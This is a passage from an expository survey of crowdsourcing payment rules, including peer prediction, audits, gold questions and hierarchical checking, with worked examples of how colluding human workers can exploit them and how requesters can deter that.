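Under this rule, collusion pays unless all five workers collude, which is the case the rule was designed for. If two workers always answer "positive" while the other three read, the two clear 13.7 cents each. Three colluders clear 18.8 cents each, and four clear 24. Even a group of five can average 30 cents each if one member dissents.

Adding a condition that stops the pair roughly doubles the cost of the job, to about $1,300. The rule must then pay 43 cents to a worker nobody agrees with and 74 cents to one who agrees with exactly three others. Even so, if one worker reads and the other copies, the two would net an average of 25.6 cents each, compared with 23.3 cents for honest workers.

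Designers must therefore know roughly how many people will collude, and nobody has that figure for real platforms. Jurca and Faltings concede that a rule built to resist groups of one size doesn't necessarily resist smaller ones. A smaller group has seen less and is less sure what the outsiders will say, so its members may expect a lie to pay better than honesty. Jurca and Faltings still expect the rule to deter smaller groups in practice, because the colluders know that the same lie would pay less than honesty if they had more information. But colluders have to decide with the information they have, and they still have reason to lie if they expect lying to pay better on average.

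Because payments can't be negative, a colluder under any of these rules can at worst earn nothing. Fines would give the designer more options, if the requester could collect them.

A stronger rule would pay more for honesty than for any other plan, for every group size and division of roles. According to Han and colleagues, nobody has found such a rule for a single question. The rules known to achieve this compare workers' answers across several tasks.

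## Does comparing answers across many tasks stop coordinated answers?

Honest readers agree more often about the same review than about two different reviews, while people who always say "positive" agree equally often in both cases. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses that difference in a payment rule for yes/no tasks.

The rule gives two workers a point if their answers match on a task they have both done. It then takes one other answer from each of them, on two different tasks, and subtracts a point if those match. A longer version uses several other tasks. If one worker says "yes" on a fraction *x* of them and the partner on a fraction *y*, the amount subtracted is

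*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*),

which is how often they would match if each answered at random in those proportions.

Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and honest workers are right 80% of the time. Two of them match on the same task with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| What both workers do | Match on the same task | Match on different tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each task honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
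| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the same list of answers, half of them "yes" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Workers therefore can't profit from giving the same answer to every task, the strategy that defeated simpler payments for agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working and reporting honestly is a Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, as long as workers who make an effort are right more than half the time. Workers can differ in ability, and the requester doesn't need to know those abilities. The tasks must look alike in advance, so that nobody can pick out the ones where effort isn't worthwhile. If workers do the work and then all swap every label, they still earn as much as they would by reporting honestly.

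In the review job, readers score 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 on average and guessers score 0. A point must still be worth more than 37.5 cents to cover the effort of reading, as it was when paying for plain matches, but the requester no longer pays for chance agreement. At 40 cents a point, readers earn 3.2 cents a review and the whole job costs about $160, compared with $1,160 when paying for plain matches.

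A single review can score −1, which would mean taking 40 cents from the worker. Adding 1 to every score, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest, would raise the cost of the job to $2,160. It is cheaper to add up each worker's scores over all 1,000 reviews and pay nothing if the total is negative. Guessers would then average about $3.60 from totals that happen to be positive, more than the $2 that readers clear, so the price of a point has to rise. At 45 cents, readers clear $6, guessers average $4 and the job costs about $180.

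### Shared lists and copied answers

The proof assumes that each worker decides what to say from their own view of the task, so it doesn't cover two people who share an answer list. At 40 cents a point, those two collect 20 cents a review for no work, while honest readers net a fifth of a cent. If all five workers use the list, the requester pays $1,000 for labels that are right half the time.

Small groups also profit from coordinating. Suppose two of the five workers are friends, and the rule scores each worker against one of the other four at random. If one friend reads each review and the other copies, they score 0.5 when paired with each other and 0.08 when paired with anyone else, for an average of 0.185. After the cost of reading, the friends earn about 6 cents each per review, about 30 times as much as an honest reader.

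Dasgupta and Ghosh deal with collusion in a footnote, where they assume that workers can't collude because they don't know who else is rating the same task. Hiding identities makes it harder for two friends to find each other among thousands of workers. But it doesn't stop workers from using a list of answers on a public forum, since any two people who have read the list can coordinate without knowing who the other is.

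Shuffling the tasks stops workers from coordinating their answers by task order. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, each worker sees the tasks in a different random order, so people who agree to alternate "yes" and "no" will match only by chance. But workers who can recognise the items can still use a shared list of answers, for example by looking up each review by its first few words.

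Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that a few trusted workers, who always make an effort and report honestly, can break up an equilibrium in which everyone else guesses. The requester doesn't need to know who they are, but the payments must be large. If 1% of partners are trusted and everyone else guesses, a worker in the review job who starts reading gains only 0.0008 points a review, so a point would have to be worth $37.50 to make reading worthwhile. At that rate, the job would cost $15,000 once everyone was honest. The trusted workers also wouldn't stop others from using a shared list, because anyone using it would still match nearly all their partners.

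### More than two answers

Exact matching causes trouble when some answers are close neighbours. Suppose workers grade how useful each review is, as poor, fair or good. For honest workers, this table shows the probability of each pair of grades on the same review, minus its probability on two different reviews:

| | Partner says "poor" | Partner says "fair" | Partner says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
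| Worker says "poor" | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Worker says "fair" | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Worker says "good" | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

If only exact matches count, honest workers score 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.16. They can raise their score to 0.20 by saying "poor" whenever they think "fair", because that adds the two entries of 0.02.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* removes this temptation with a rule called Correlated Agreement. It counts two answers as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive, so "poor" and "fair" now match. As before, the rule adds a point for a match on the same task and subtracts one for a match on different tasks. An honest pair's average score is

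Σ max(Δ*ᵢⱼ*, 0), where Δ*ᵢⱼ* = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*).

Here P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that two honest workers answer *i* and *j* on the same task. The honest score is the sum of the positive entries, which is 0.20 in the example. Whatever rule the workers use to turn what they see into answers, each entry counts at most once, so no rule can score higher than that sum. A worker who always gives the same answer scores zero on average, because every row and column adds up to zero.

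The guarantee, known as informed truthfulness, allows some other strategies to earn as much as honesty. In the example, workers who say "poor" for both lower grades still earn 0.20. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is strictly best against an honest partner when no two rows or columns have the same pattern of signs. The example doesn't meet this condition because "poor" and "fair" have the same pattern.

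Two workers and three tasks are enough for the payment rule to work if the requester already knows the signs of the correlations between workers' answers. Otherwise, the requester can estimate the signs from the answers, using each half of the tasks to set the rule for the other half. Workers have little to gain from distorting these estimates, because honest workers earn the most when the signs are correct. The number of tasks required grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so five-star ratings need about 16 times as many tasks as yes/no questions.

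The same paper checked how often neighbouring answers matter, using 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave each other's work. Exact matching is safe only if one student giving a grade makes another student less likely to give each of the other grades. That was true for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. For roughly half of the 104 questions, only certain relabellings of the answers could tie with honesty under Correlated Agreement. The researchers assumed the students graded honestly, and nobody was paid under either rule, so the data show how grades are correlated, which is useful for choosing a rule, but not how people would respond to it.

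### Paying for information

A more general approach is to pay workers for how well their answers help to predict a partner's. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) credits it to Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck. The payment is the mutual information between the two workers' answers, a standard measure of how closely two things are related:

Σ P(*a*, *b*) log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))],

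where P(*a*, *b*) is now the probability that they report *a* and *b* on the same task.

Workers can't increase the mutual information between their answers and a partner's by altering their own answers at random or according to a fixed scheme. Honesty is therefore each worker's best choice whatever strategy the partner uses, which makes the rule dominantly truthful. This holds only if the partner's answers are related to the worker's through the task alone. A worker who has seen the partner's answers can raise the mutual information by copying them. Two workers who copy from the same balanced list of answers share 1 bit per task, compared with 0.096 bits for honest workers who are each right 80% of the time.

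A requester also has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of answers. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, explains that the average payment can't exactly equal mutual information, because the average payment from *d* tasks is always a polynomial of degree at most *d* in the probabilities, while mutual information contains a logarithm. The exact guarantee therefore needs an unlimited number of tasks.

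Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, had already found a way round the problem by replacing mutual information with a polynomial. The rule divides the tasks into two groups. In each group, it counts how often the two workers gave each pair of answers, puts the counts in a square table and calculates the table's determinant. For yes/no tasks, this is

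(both "yes") × (both "no") − (only the first "yes") × (only the second "yes").

The payment is the product of the two determinants. If two people have opposite tastes, both determinants tend to be negative, but their product is still positive, so neither person gains by pretending to agree.

For *C* possible answers, the rule needs at least 2*C* tasks. Kong proves that answering honestly is then a dominant strategy, and that no other combination of strategies pays workers more than when they all answer honestly. The requester doesn't need to know in advance how workers' answers are correlated. However, the result requires that the tasks look alike beforehand, that each worker uses the same strategy on every task, and that workers don't communicate before they finish.

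Four yes/no tasks are therefore enough in principle, but the payments are very erratic. Two workers who are right 80% of the time would get nothing from 92% of such batches, a positive payment from 6% and a negative one from 2%. Five-star ratings need ten tasks, and with ten, the payment can be nonzero only if each worker uses every rating exactly once in each half. If all ratings are equally common, that happens in fewer than one batch in 600. Payments vary less in larger batches, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how quickly the variability falls as the number of tasks grows.

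The newer paper by Kong proves that the minimum of 2*C* tasks can't be lowered without weakening the guarantee. If one worker gives five-star ratings and the other answers yes or no, the first worker's average payment must always be zero. Kong also offers a rule that needs four tasks however many answers are possible, but it resists only workers who relabel their answers, ignore the task or mix the two.

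The table compares the four rules on balanced yes/no tasks, again with honest workers who are right 80% of the time. The scores are in different units, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Rule | Tasks needed | Both honest | Both always "yes" | Shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correlated Agreement | 3 if the signs are known, otherwise many | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
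| Mutual information | Unlimited for an exact guarantee | 0.096 | 0 | 1 |
| Kong's determinants | 4 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.25 |

The later rules handle more kinds of answers and need less prior knowledge, but they are no better against a shared list.

### Turning scores into pay

These guarantees concern average scores, so they hold only if pay rises in proportion to the score. Requesters often prefer a threshold, such as a bonus for everyone who scores above a certain mark. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that a threshold can make lying profitable again. The Peer Truth Serum, one of the rules they examine, pays more for matching on a rare answer. If 20% of labels are "negative", a match on "negative" earns 5 points and a match on "positive" earns 1.25. A worker who needs 5 points for a bonus is most likely to get it by always saying "negative",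 because that works whenever the partner says "negative" too, while an honest worker succeeds only when both of them see a negative review.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which requires that honesty be at least as likely as any lie to reach any given score. A lottery can meet this standard by turning the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a score of −1 would give no chance of winning and a score of 1 would guarantee the prize. Honest workers who are right 80% of the time would then win 59% of draws, guessers 50% and people with a shared list 75%. The lottery makes pay depend more on luck, so pay reflects effort less clearly. Splitting the tasks into several groups and holding a separate draw for each reduces this problem.

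They also propose a rule for yes/no tasks called enforced agreement, which sets a quota for each answer. If the quota is ten of each in a batch of 20 and a worker says "yes" every time, the rule changes ten of those answers at random and then pays for matches. In their tests, a version with equal quotas usually reflected effort better than other rules that met the standard. The guarantee covers one worker who lies while the partner is honest. Two workers who share a list of answers can include ten of each, so the rule changes nothing and they match on all 20.

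### Crowds that include hostile workers

Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, ask whether a payment rule can still motivate ordinary workers when a fraction α of the crowd is hostile and can coordinate however it likes. They model the ordinary workers as wanting money and acting independently.

Their simplest rule pays each worker according to a version of mutual information that avoids logarithms:

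½ Σ |P(*a*, *b*) − P(*a*)P(*b*)|.

The requester estimates this from the worker's answers and those of a randomly chosen partner, who may be hostile. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that in a large crowd with many tasks, the workers who aren't hostile can gain at most about 4α by lying, where α is the fraction who are. This limit is reassuring only if α is tiny, since with 2% hostile workers it is 0.08, as much as an honest reader's entire score in the review job.

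A more elaborate rule compares each worker with every other worker on separate sets of tasks. It then uses a learning algorithm designed to recover the usual pattern of agreement even when a few of those sets are corrupt. If the other workers all use the same strategy, the most a worker can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the numbers of workers and tasks grow. But the algorithm is proven to work only when at most one worker in 900 is hostile. The researchers point out that a better algorithm would raise that limit.

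They also adapt the idea to the Dawid–Skene model. The rule divides workers into three groups. It estimates error rates from the first group's answers, uses those rates and the second group's answers to infer the labels, and pays the third group for agreeing with the labels in an informative way. This makes it harder for two friends to raise each other's pay, because a worker's pay depends on people in other groups. Friends could still do it if there were enough of them to fill all three groups.

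This work is purely theoretical. Its model includes workers who coordinate for reasons other than money and workers who seek money independently, but none who coordinate to make money, as ordinary colluders do. If a requester counted paid colluders as hostile, the proof would still guarantee that everyone else has a reason to be honest, but the colluders could still profit.

*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) studies a different mixture: experts, who can give probabilities, and non-experts, who can only say which outcome seems more likely. The payment rules are meant to make both groups report in the form that suits what they know. In a Mechanical Turk experiment about the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers found that letting people choose the form could make predictions more accurate. Neither that experiment nor the study of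 course grades was designed to test payments against real colluders.

### When everyone reports the same easy feature

Workers can coordinate without a list if the task itself contains something easy to agree on. Kong describes people who collude to report the first letter of a question without reading it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* suggests that students could grade essays by length, or that people could label pictures by the colour of the top-left pixel. Such a cue varies from task to task, so answers based on it pass the test that catches workers who give the same answer every time. Shuffling the tasks doesn't help, because the cue is part of the task.

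Suppose a forum post tells workers to answer "positive" if a review has more than 100 words. If a fraction *q* of the reviews are that long, two people who follow the post score

1 − [*q*² + (1 − *q*)²] = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

If half the reviews are over 100 words, coordinating on length pays 0.50 on average, the same as using a shared list. Coordinating on a feature pays better than honest judgement by people who are right 80% of the time, as long as the feature appears in between 10% and 90% of the items. For the less accurate readers in the review job, the range is about 4% to 96%.

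If a review's length is unrelated to whether it is favourable, a worker who judges honestly scores zero on average when compared with workers who judge by length. In the review job, judging by length pays better than judging honestly once about 14% of the other workers do it, even before counting the effort it saves. With more accurate workers, who are right 80% of the time, the threshold is about 26%.

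*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows that Correlated Agreement can resist a cue if the positive entries in the table for honest judgements have a larger sum than those in the table for the cue. On yes/no tasks, this sum cannot exceed 0.50. A cue that everyone can see and that splits the items in half reaches that limit, so honest workers could at best equal it, and only if they never made a mistake.

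Experience won't necessarily make workers honest again. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that workers who adjust their behaviour based on past rewards will come to report honestly under Correlated Agreement, for one broad family of learning methods. That is encouraging after the Trick or Treat experiment, but players in that experiment started lying because it paid more, and a good cue also pays more than honest work.

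One possible response is to reward what careful workers know beyond the obvious. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, design payments that do this, assuming that more sophisticated workers know what less sophisticated ones believe. This is plausible for obvious cues, since a teacher marking essays can probably guess what mark someone would give after checking only the length. It is much less plausible when the low-effort answer comes from a private list, or from a language model that careful workers haven't consulted.

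The alternative is to compare some answers with the truth. Xi Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proposed such spot checks in 2016, after pointing out that workers might coordinate on an unintended cue. A worker who judges reviews by their word count, for example, will get many of the checked reviews wrong, no matter how many others do the same.

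## How much checking, and how large a penalty, deters a colluding group?

Checking answers against the truth costs money, so requesters want to know how few checks they need. That depends on how much a worker stands to lose.

Suppose a task has a clear right answer, such as copying a serial number from a photo. Workers get it right if they make the effort and wrong if they make up an answer. The requester pays *w* for an answer, and the effort costs the worker *c*. The requester audits the task with probability *q*, checking the answers against the correct one. A worker whose answer fails loses the pay and owes a penalty *F*.

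An honest worker nets *w* − *c*. A worker who makes up an answer expects (1 − *q*)*w* − *qF*. Honesty pays at least as well when

*q*(*w* + *F*) ≥ *c*.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the effort that cheating saves.

A group of *g* workers who all receive the same task can do it once and share the answer. Making one up saves the group only one worker's effort, but it puts *g* payments at risk. The condition becomes

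*qg*(*w* + *F*) ≥ *c*.

If an answer pays 5 cents and takes 3 cents of effort, the requester has to audit at least this share of tasks:

| | One worker | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 cents | 30% | 6% |
| No penalty | 60% | 12% |

A group is therefore easier to deter from making up answers than a lone worker is. A requester who doesn't know which workers are in groups has to plan for lone workers and audit 30% of tasks.

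### Copies of a careful answer pass every check

Audits don't deter copying. At best, they lead a group that makes up answers to copy a careful member instead. More audits or heavier penalties won't help, because each copy is right exactly as often as an honest worker's answer. If one member of a group of five transcribes a serial number properly, all five answers are right and pass. The data is unharmed, but the requester has paid for four answers it didn't need. In the review job, the requester gets one judgment instead of five, and accuracy falls from 83.7% to 70%.

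Reviews are also harder to audit than serial numbers. Honest readers get 30% of them wrong, and guessers get half of them right, so an audit catches a guesser only 20 percentage points more often than a reader. The condition for a lone worker is now

0.2*q*(*w* + *F*) ≥ 3,

which means that *q*(*w* + *F*) must be at least 15 cents. With 5 cents of pay and a 5-cent penalty, even auditing every review isn't enough. For a group of five that shares one answer, the figure is only 3 cents, and auditing 30% of reviews would do.

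Honest readers also lose 30% of those 15 cents, or 4.5 cents an answer. Their effort costs another 3 cents, so they need at least 7.5 cents an answer to break even, whether the requester relies on frequent audits or heavy penalties.

A requester that can't fine workers could pay only for correct answers among those it audits. Suppose it audits 5% of the reviews and pays $3 for each correct answer. A worker who reads the reviews expects 10.5 cents a review, or 7.5 cents after subtracting the value of the effort. A guesser also expects 7.5 cents, so a slightly higher payment would make reading the better choice. The job costs about $525 plus 50 expert checks, compared with $1,160 when the requester pays 40 cents a match. Five workers who copy one reader would each net 9.9 cents a review, so their only gain over reading separately is the effort they save.

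### Audits combined with a majority vote

The most detailed analysis of audits and collusion comes from a neighbouring field, in which companies and research projects send calculations to strangers' computers. In *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Crowdsourcing Computation under Collusion* (2015), Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues study a requester that gives the same task to an odd number of workers, at least three. If the requester audits, it pays every worker who was right and fines every worker who was wrong. Otherwise it accepts the majority answer and pays only the workers who gave it.

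In the model, some workers belong to secret groups. Either one member does the task and the rest copy, or all of them submit the same made-up answer. The model assumes that separate cheating groups also choose the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the requester. It also assumes that honest workers never make mistakes and that nobody can guess the right answer.

How much a group of *g* workers gains by cheating depends on the other workers:

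| Situation | Group's gain from cheating instead of working |
|---|---|
| Cheaters have a majority whatever the group does | *gw* + *c* − *qg*(2*w* + *F*) |
| The group decides the majority | *c* − *qg*(*w* + *F*) |
| Honest workers have a majority whatever the group does | *c* − *gw* − *qgF* |

When the group decides the majority, the basic audit condition applies. Cheating is most tempting when cheaters already have a majority, because honest workers then earn nothing unless the requester happens to audit. If cheating loses money even then, every group does better by being honest, whatever the others do. Universal honesty is then the only Nash equilibrium. This requires

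*q* > (*gw* + *c*) / [*g*(2*w* + *F*)].

With the same pay, effort and 5-cent penalty as before, the threshold is 53% for lone workers and 37% for a group of five. Since the threshold is highest for lone workers, a requester who meets it doesn't need to know how large the groups are.

Paying only the majority therefore raises the necessary audit rate from 30% to 53%. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2013), compares this rule with paying everyone or paying nobody when the requester doesn't audit a task. Both alternatives bring back the basic condition, because a worker's pay no longer depends on the other workers' answers. The paper concludes that a company would never choose to pay only the majority, since paying everyone costs the same when all workers are honest and requires fewer audits.

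Paying nobody without an audit saves on wages, but workers will take the job only if their expected pay covers their effort. At 5 cents an answer, that means auditing more than 60% of tasks. For one worker, this is the cheaper option if an audit costs less than

*w*(*w*/*c* − 1)(*w*/*F* + 1),

which is 6.7 cents here. If audits cost more, the requester should pay for every answer and audit less often.

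Under majority pay, raising the fine from 5 to 20 cents cuts the necessary audit rate from 53% to 27%, and a fine of 95 cents cuts it to 8%. Raising pay reduces the audit rate much less. According to a theorem in the 2015 paper, when the fine is less than twice the cost of effort, the requester profits most by raising pay almost to the value of the answer. The theorem can't be right in general, because the requester also has to pay the higher wages. With three workers and an audit that costs 20 cents, doubling pay to 10 cents would add 15 cents in wages and save about a quarter of a cent in audits.

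Fernández Anta and colleagues also simulated groups of 3, 9 and 27 workers, in which just over half the workers acted alone. Effort cost a worker 0.1 units, pay ranged from 0.1 to 2, and fines ranged from 0 to 20. An audit cost 100 units, which was also the value of a correct answer. With pay of 1 and a fine of 20, the formula gives an audit rate of 5% of tasks. Removing the fine while keeping pay at 1 raises the rate to 55%.

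They compared an audit rate at which all workers are honest with lower rates at which workers sometimes cheat. Colluders either followed the requester's suggested strategy, did whatever paid them more, or cheated with a random probability. In most settings, the requester, the lone workers and the colluders all earned more when every worker was honest, and the answer was always right only in that case. But they assumed that workers would be honest at the higher audit rate, so the simulation doesn't test whether real people would be.

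The theory also requires the requester to keep auditing after everyone has become honest, when audits no longer find anything. The 2013 paper shows that if the requester is free to stop, universal honesty is stable only if audits cost nothing. Suppose an audit costs 20 cents, an answer 5 cents, and accepting a wrong answer another 95 cents. With one worker and a 5-cent fine, in equilibrium the worker cheats 20% of the time and the requester audits 30% of the time, so the requester accepts a wrong answer 14% of the time. Publishing an audit rate and letting an outsider draw the tasks to audit would make the threat of audits more believable.

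### When one worker is better than several

If audits keep workers honest and honest workers never make mistakes, a company has no reason to hire more than one. Fernández Anta and colleagues prove this for a company that can choose how many workers to hire. When each audit costs 20 cents, one worker costs 11 cents a task, including the audits, while three workers under majority pay cost nearly 26 cents and give the same answer.

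The contrast is larger with volunteers who find the work no burden and want only recognition. One such volunteer and a tiny chance of an audit are enough to deter cheating. Under majority pay, the requester might still have to audit up to half the tasks, because volunteers would want to side with a cheating majority.

Redundancy can work better than auditing when audits are very expensive. The 2013 paper finds cases in which a requester does better by letting each worker cheat occasionally and relying on the others to outvote the cheaters, although the requester will then accept some wrong answers.

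Hiring one worker also removes any chance to copy, but it doesn't suit the review job, which needs several opinions. Fernández Anta and colleagues hold that the requester isn't harmed when colluders save effort. That is true for a calculation with one right answer, but not when the requester wants five separate judgments.

### Penalties that build up over time

Few platforms can fine a worker, but many can refuse pay or close an account. Closing an account works like a fine because the worker loses future earnings. Suppose a worker nets 2 cents a task and expects 100 more tasks. A worker caught cheating then loses $2 in future earnings plus the 5 cents for the current answer, so auditing 1.5% of tasks is enough to deter cheating.

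The threat weakens as fewer tasks remain, so the necessary audit rate rises from 12% with ten tasks left to 60% on the last task. A requester can audit more towards the end or withhold pay until the work is finished. Suppose the requester pays for serial numbers in batches of 20 and rejects the whole batch if an audit finds one wrong answer. Making up one answer then risks losing $1, so auditing 3% of answers is enough without a fine.

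Batch rejection is much harsher when honest workers make mistakes. At the same audit rate, an honest worker who is right 70% of the time would lose about one batch in six.

A penalty can't exceed the cost of starting again under another name. If opening a new account takes 10 cents' worth of trouble, exclusion is only a 10-cent penalty and the necessary audit rate rises to 20%. Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. Giving newcomers only the worst jobs does too, but it also penalizes honest newcomers.

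In *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (2015), Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues add punishment by other workers. The requester fines each cheater in proportion to the number of cheaters it catches, so with a basic fine of 5 cents, five cheaters would owe 25 cents each. After each round, it also tells everyone how many different answers it received. If there was more than one, the workers all start cheating, which makes later rounds less profitable for whoever broke ranks. The requester must audit with a probability between

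*c*/(*w* + *F*⌈*n*/2⌉) and (*w* + *c*)/(2*w* + *nF*),

where *n* is the number of workers and the brackets mean rounding up. With five workers and the usual figures, the range is 15% to 23%. At 20%, a worker whom the others are punishing can expect to lose at least 1 cent a round, while an honest worker normally gains 2.

This would fail in the review job, where five honest readers disagree about 83% of the time. They would probably start punishing each other after the first review, and the requester would then pay for worthless answers.

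A second version lets workers cheat occasionally and punishes them only when the number of wrong answers is suspicious. Fernández Anta and colleagues simulated it for 200 rounds with 9, 27 and 81 workers, just over half of whom started out cheating at least half the time. With audits in 17% of rounds, the requester got the right answer much more often than with the one-round rule, which audited over a third of rounds. The second version did about as well as an older method in which the requester and workers gradually adjust their behaviour. However, the simulation assumed that cheaters reformed after one round of punishment under this version but never reformed under the one-round rule. The researchers left colluding groups to future work.

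### Keeping gold questions secret

A gold question is an audit that the requester prepares in advance. The requester can reuse one correct answer to check hundreds of workers, which is much cheaper than having an expert check each worker's answers. The deterrent works only if workers cannot tell which questions are gold.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a company that pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on a sample of checked answers. In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of error falls exponentially as the sample grows. The paper finds that when annotators can adjust their effort to the test, the corresponding rate is only 1/√(*n* log *n*) for *n* checked answers, so increasing the checks from 100 to 400 reduces it by a little more than half.

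It concludes that good gold questions have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary questions. In experiments with human preference data, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey attention checks, which instruct people to pick a particular answer.

Colluders can find gold questions without knowing any answers. Suppose each worker gets 80 reviews drawn from 10,000, plus the same 20 gold questions. Two workers who compare their lists will find the 20 gold questions and, on average, less than one other review in common. They can answer the shared questions carefully and make up the rest. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) points out that students who grade each other's homework can do this by asking whether a friend also had to grade a particular app.

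Gold questions are harder to find when the requester uses more of them and shows each one to fewer workers. The requester can also choose which answers to audit after everyone has submitted, so that nobody can identify those tasks in advance, but it then loses the savings from reusing gold answers. The requester could also learn from experience when an expert's opinion is worth buying.

### Workers who check other workers

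If the requester audits a fixed share of workers, the number of audits grows in proportion to the size of the crowd. De Alfaro and colleagues calculate that share when workers can choose how careful to be. Suppose each worker does 20 tasks, and the requester wants an error rate of at most 10%. At that rate, cutting errors by another percentage point costs the worker 0.1 cents a task, or 2 cents in all. The requester checks one answer from each worker it audits and imposes a $10 penalty if the answer is wrong. Cutting errors by one percentage point therefore saves the worker, on average, 10 cents times the chance of an audit. To match the 2-cent cost, the requester must audit 20% of workers, or 200 people in a crowd of 1,000 and 20,000 in a crowd of 100,000.

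One proposal is to arrange the workers in a tree, so that other workers check most of them and the requester checks only a few. The requester checks one answer from each of the 20 workers at the top. Each of those workers repeats one task from each of 20 workers on the level below, and the same pattern continues down the tree. Three levels hold 8,420 workers, but the requester still checks only 20 answers. The 8,000 workers at the bottom do 160,000 tasks, and the checking adds about 5% more answers.

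Workers at the top are careful because the requester checks them. Their answers are therefore reliable enough to keep the next level careful, and the same argument applies at every level below. The incentive doesn't weaken with depth as long as the penalty *C* satisfies

*C* ≥ (marginal cost of accuracy × number of tasks) / (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the highest acceptable error rate. In the example, the penalty must be at least $2.50. That is 50 cents more than if an infallible supervisor checked everyone, because workers sometimes lose money when the person above them is wrong. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium is then honest. The result also holds for workers of different ability, provided that the crowd is accurate enough on average, although the least able may still fall short.

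Workers have to know their level in the tree, though not who is above or below them. If they didn't know their level, each of the 8,420 workers would see only a 0.24% chance of being checked by the requester. Always giving the same answer would then be an equilibrium and would pay better than honesty.

The proof applies only to workers who decide separately, and a tree is weak against a group that controls a whole branch. A branch, meaning one worker at the top and everyone below, has 421 accounts. If they all label every review "positive", their answers match, and only the account at the top risks a penalty. The expected penalty is $1.25, while the group saves about $250 worth of effort. Auditing 20% of the same accounts directly, with the $10 penalty, would cost the group about $420 in penalties. Assigning places in the tree at random keeps small groups apart, but someone with thousands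 of accounts could still control large parts of a branch.

### Do payments for agreement reduce the need for audits?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that auditing some tasks and using peer prediction for the rest can require more audits than auditing alone. In their model, workers can either make an effort to judge an item or base their answers on an easy feature that everyone can see.

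Go back to the workers who judge reviews by whether they have more than 100 words. Half the reviews do, and length is unrelated to whether a review is favourable. An audited answer earns a point for matching the expert on the same review and loses one for matching on two different reviews. Honest readers average 0.2 points, and people who go by length average zero. If a point is worth 40 cents and unaudited answers earn flat pay, reading is worth the effort when

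*q* × 0.2 × 40 ≥ 3,

so the requester must audit 37.5% of reviews. At that rate, reading is worthwhile whatever anyone else does.

If the requester replaces the flat pay with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, also at 40 cents a point, workers who all go by length earn 20 cents on each unaudited review. A worker who starts reading while the others go by length gives that up, so the requester must audit 82% of reviews to make reading worthwhile. For universal honesty to pay better than everyone going by length, it must audit 80%. In this example, adding peer prediction more than doubles the number of audits required.

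Gao and colleagues prove a general version for any peer prediction rule under which workers could earn more by all following the easy feature than by working honestly, even if honest work took no effort. Under such a rule, making honesty the best equilibrium for everyone takes at least as many audits as making it each worker's best choice under flat pay. If the feature's values are equally common, the result covers every rule they knew of that doesn't require advance knowledge of how answers are distributed. Audits can be imperfect, but they must reward careful work enough to make up for the effort it takes.

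The result depends on what the requester wants. If honesty only needs to be one equilibrium among several, the 40-cent rule needs no audits, because reading is already worthwhile when the others read. Gao and colleagues also count only audits and ignore the cost of pay, which makes sense for students who earn marks. They report that a grading system with audits and flat rewards worked well in a large class over three years. They also suggest that auditing in response to suspicious answers might be more efficient than the random audits in their model.

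Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that peer prediction can replace a lot of auditing. They rate each payment rule by the share of tasks a requester would have to audit to motivate workers equally well. In their simulation, 50 workers each did 50 tasks. Each task had four possible answers and went to five workers. Accuracy rates came from Mechanical Turk data. Each worker's pay depended on how many others they outscored and could not fall below zero.

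At a moderate level of effort, the Peer Truth Serum and paying for plain agreement both did better than auditing 60% of tasks. Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than auditing 50%. Kong's determinant rule did poorly because its scores were erratic.

The two papers disagree partly because they address different questions. Xu and colleagues assume that workers report what they see and all make the same effort, then measure how well pay responds if one worker slackens. Their workers have no easy feature to follow and no way to collude. Plain agreement does very well in this test, though it is one of the easiest rules for a group to exploit. The simulation is somewhat reassuring for a requester who mainly worries about laziness among strangers, but Gao and colleagues' result is more relevant to groups that coordinate.

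### When penalties fall on honest workers

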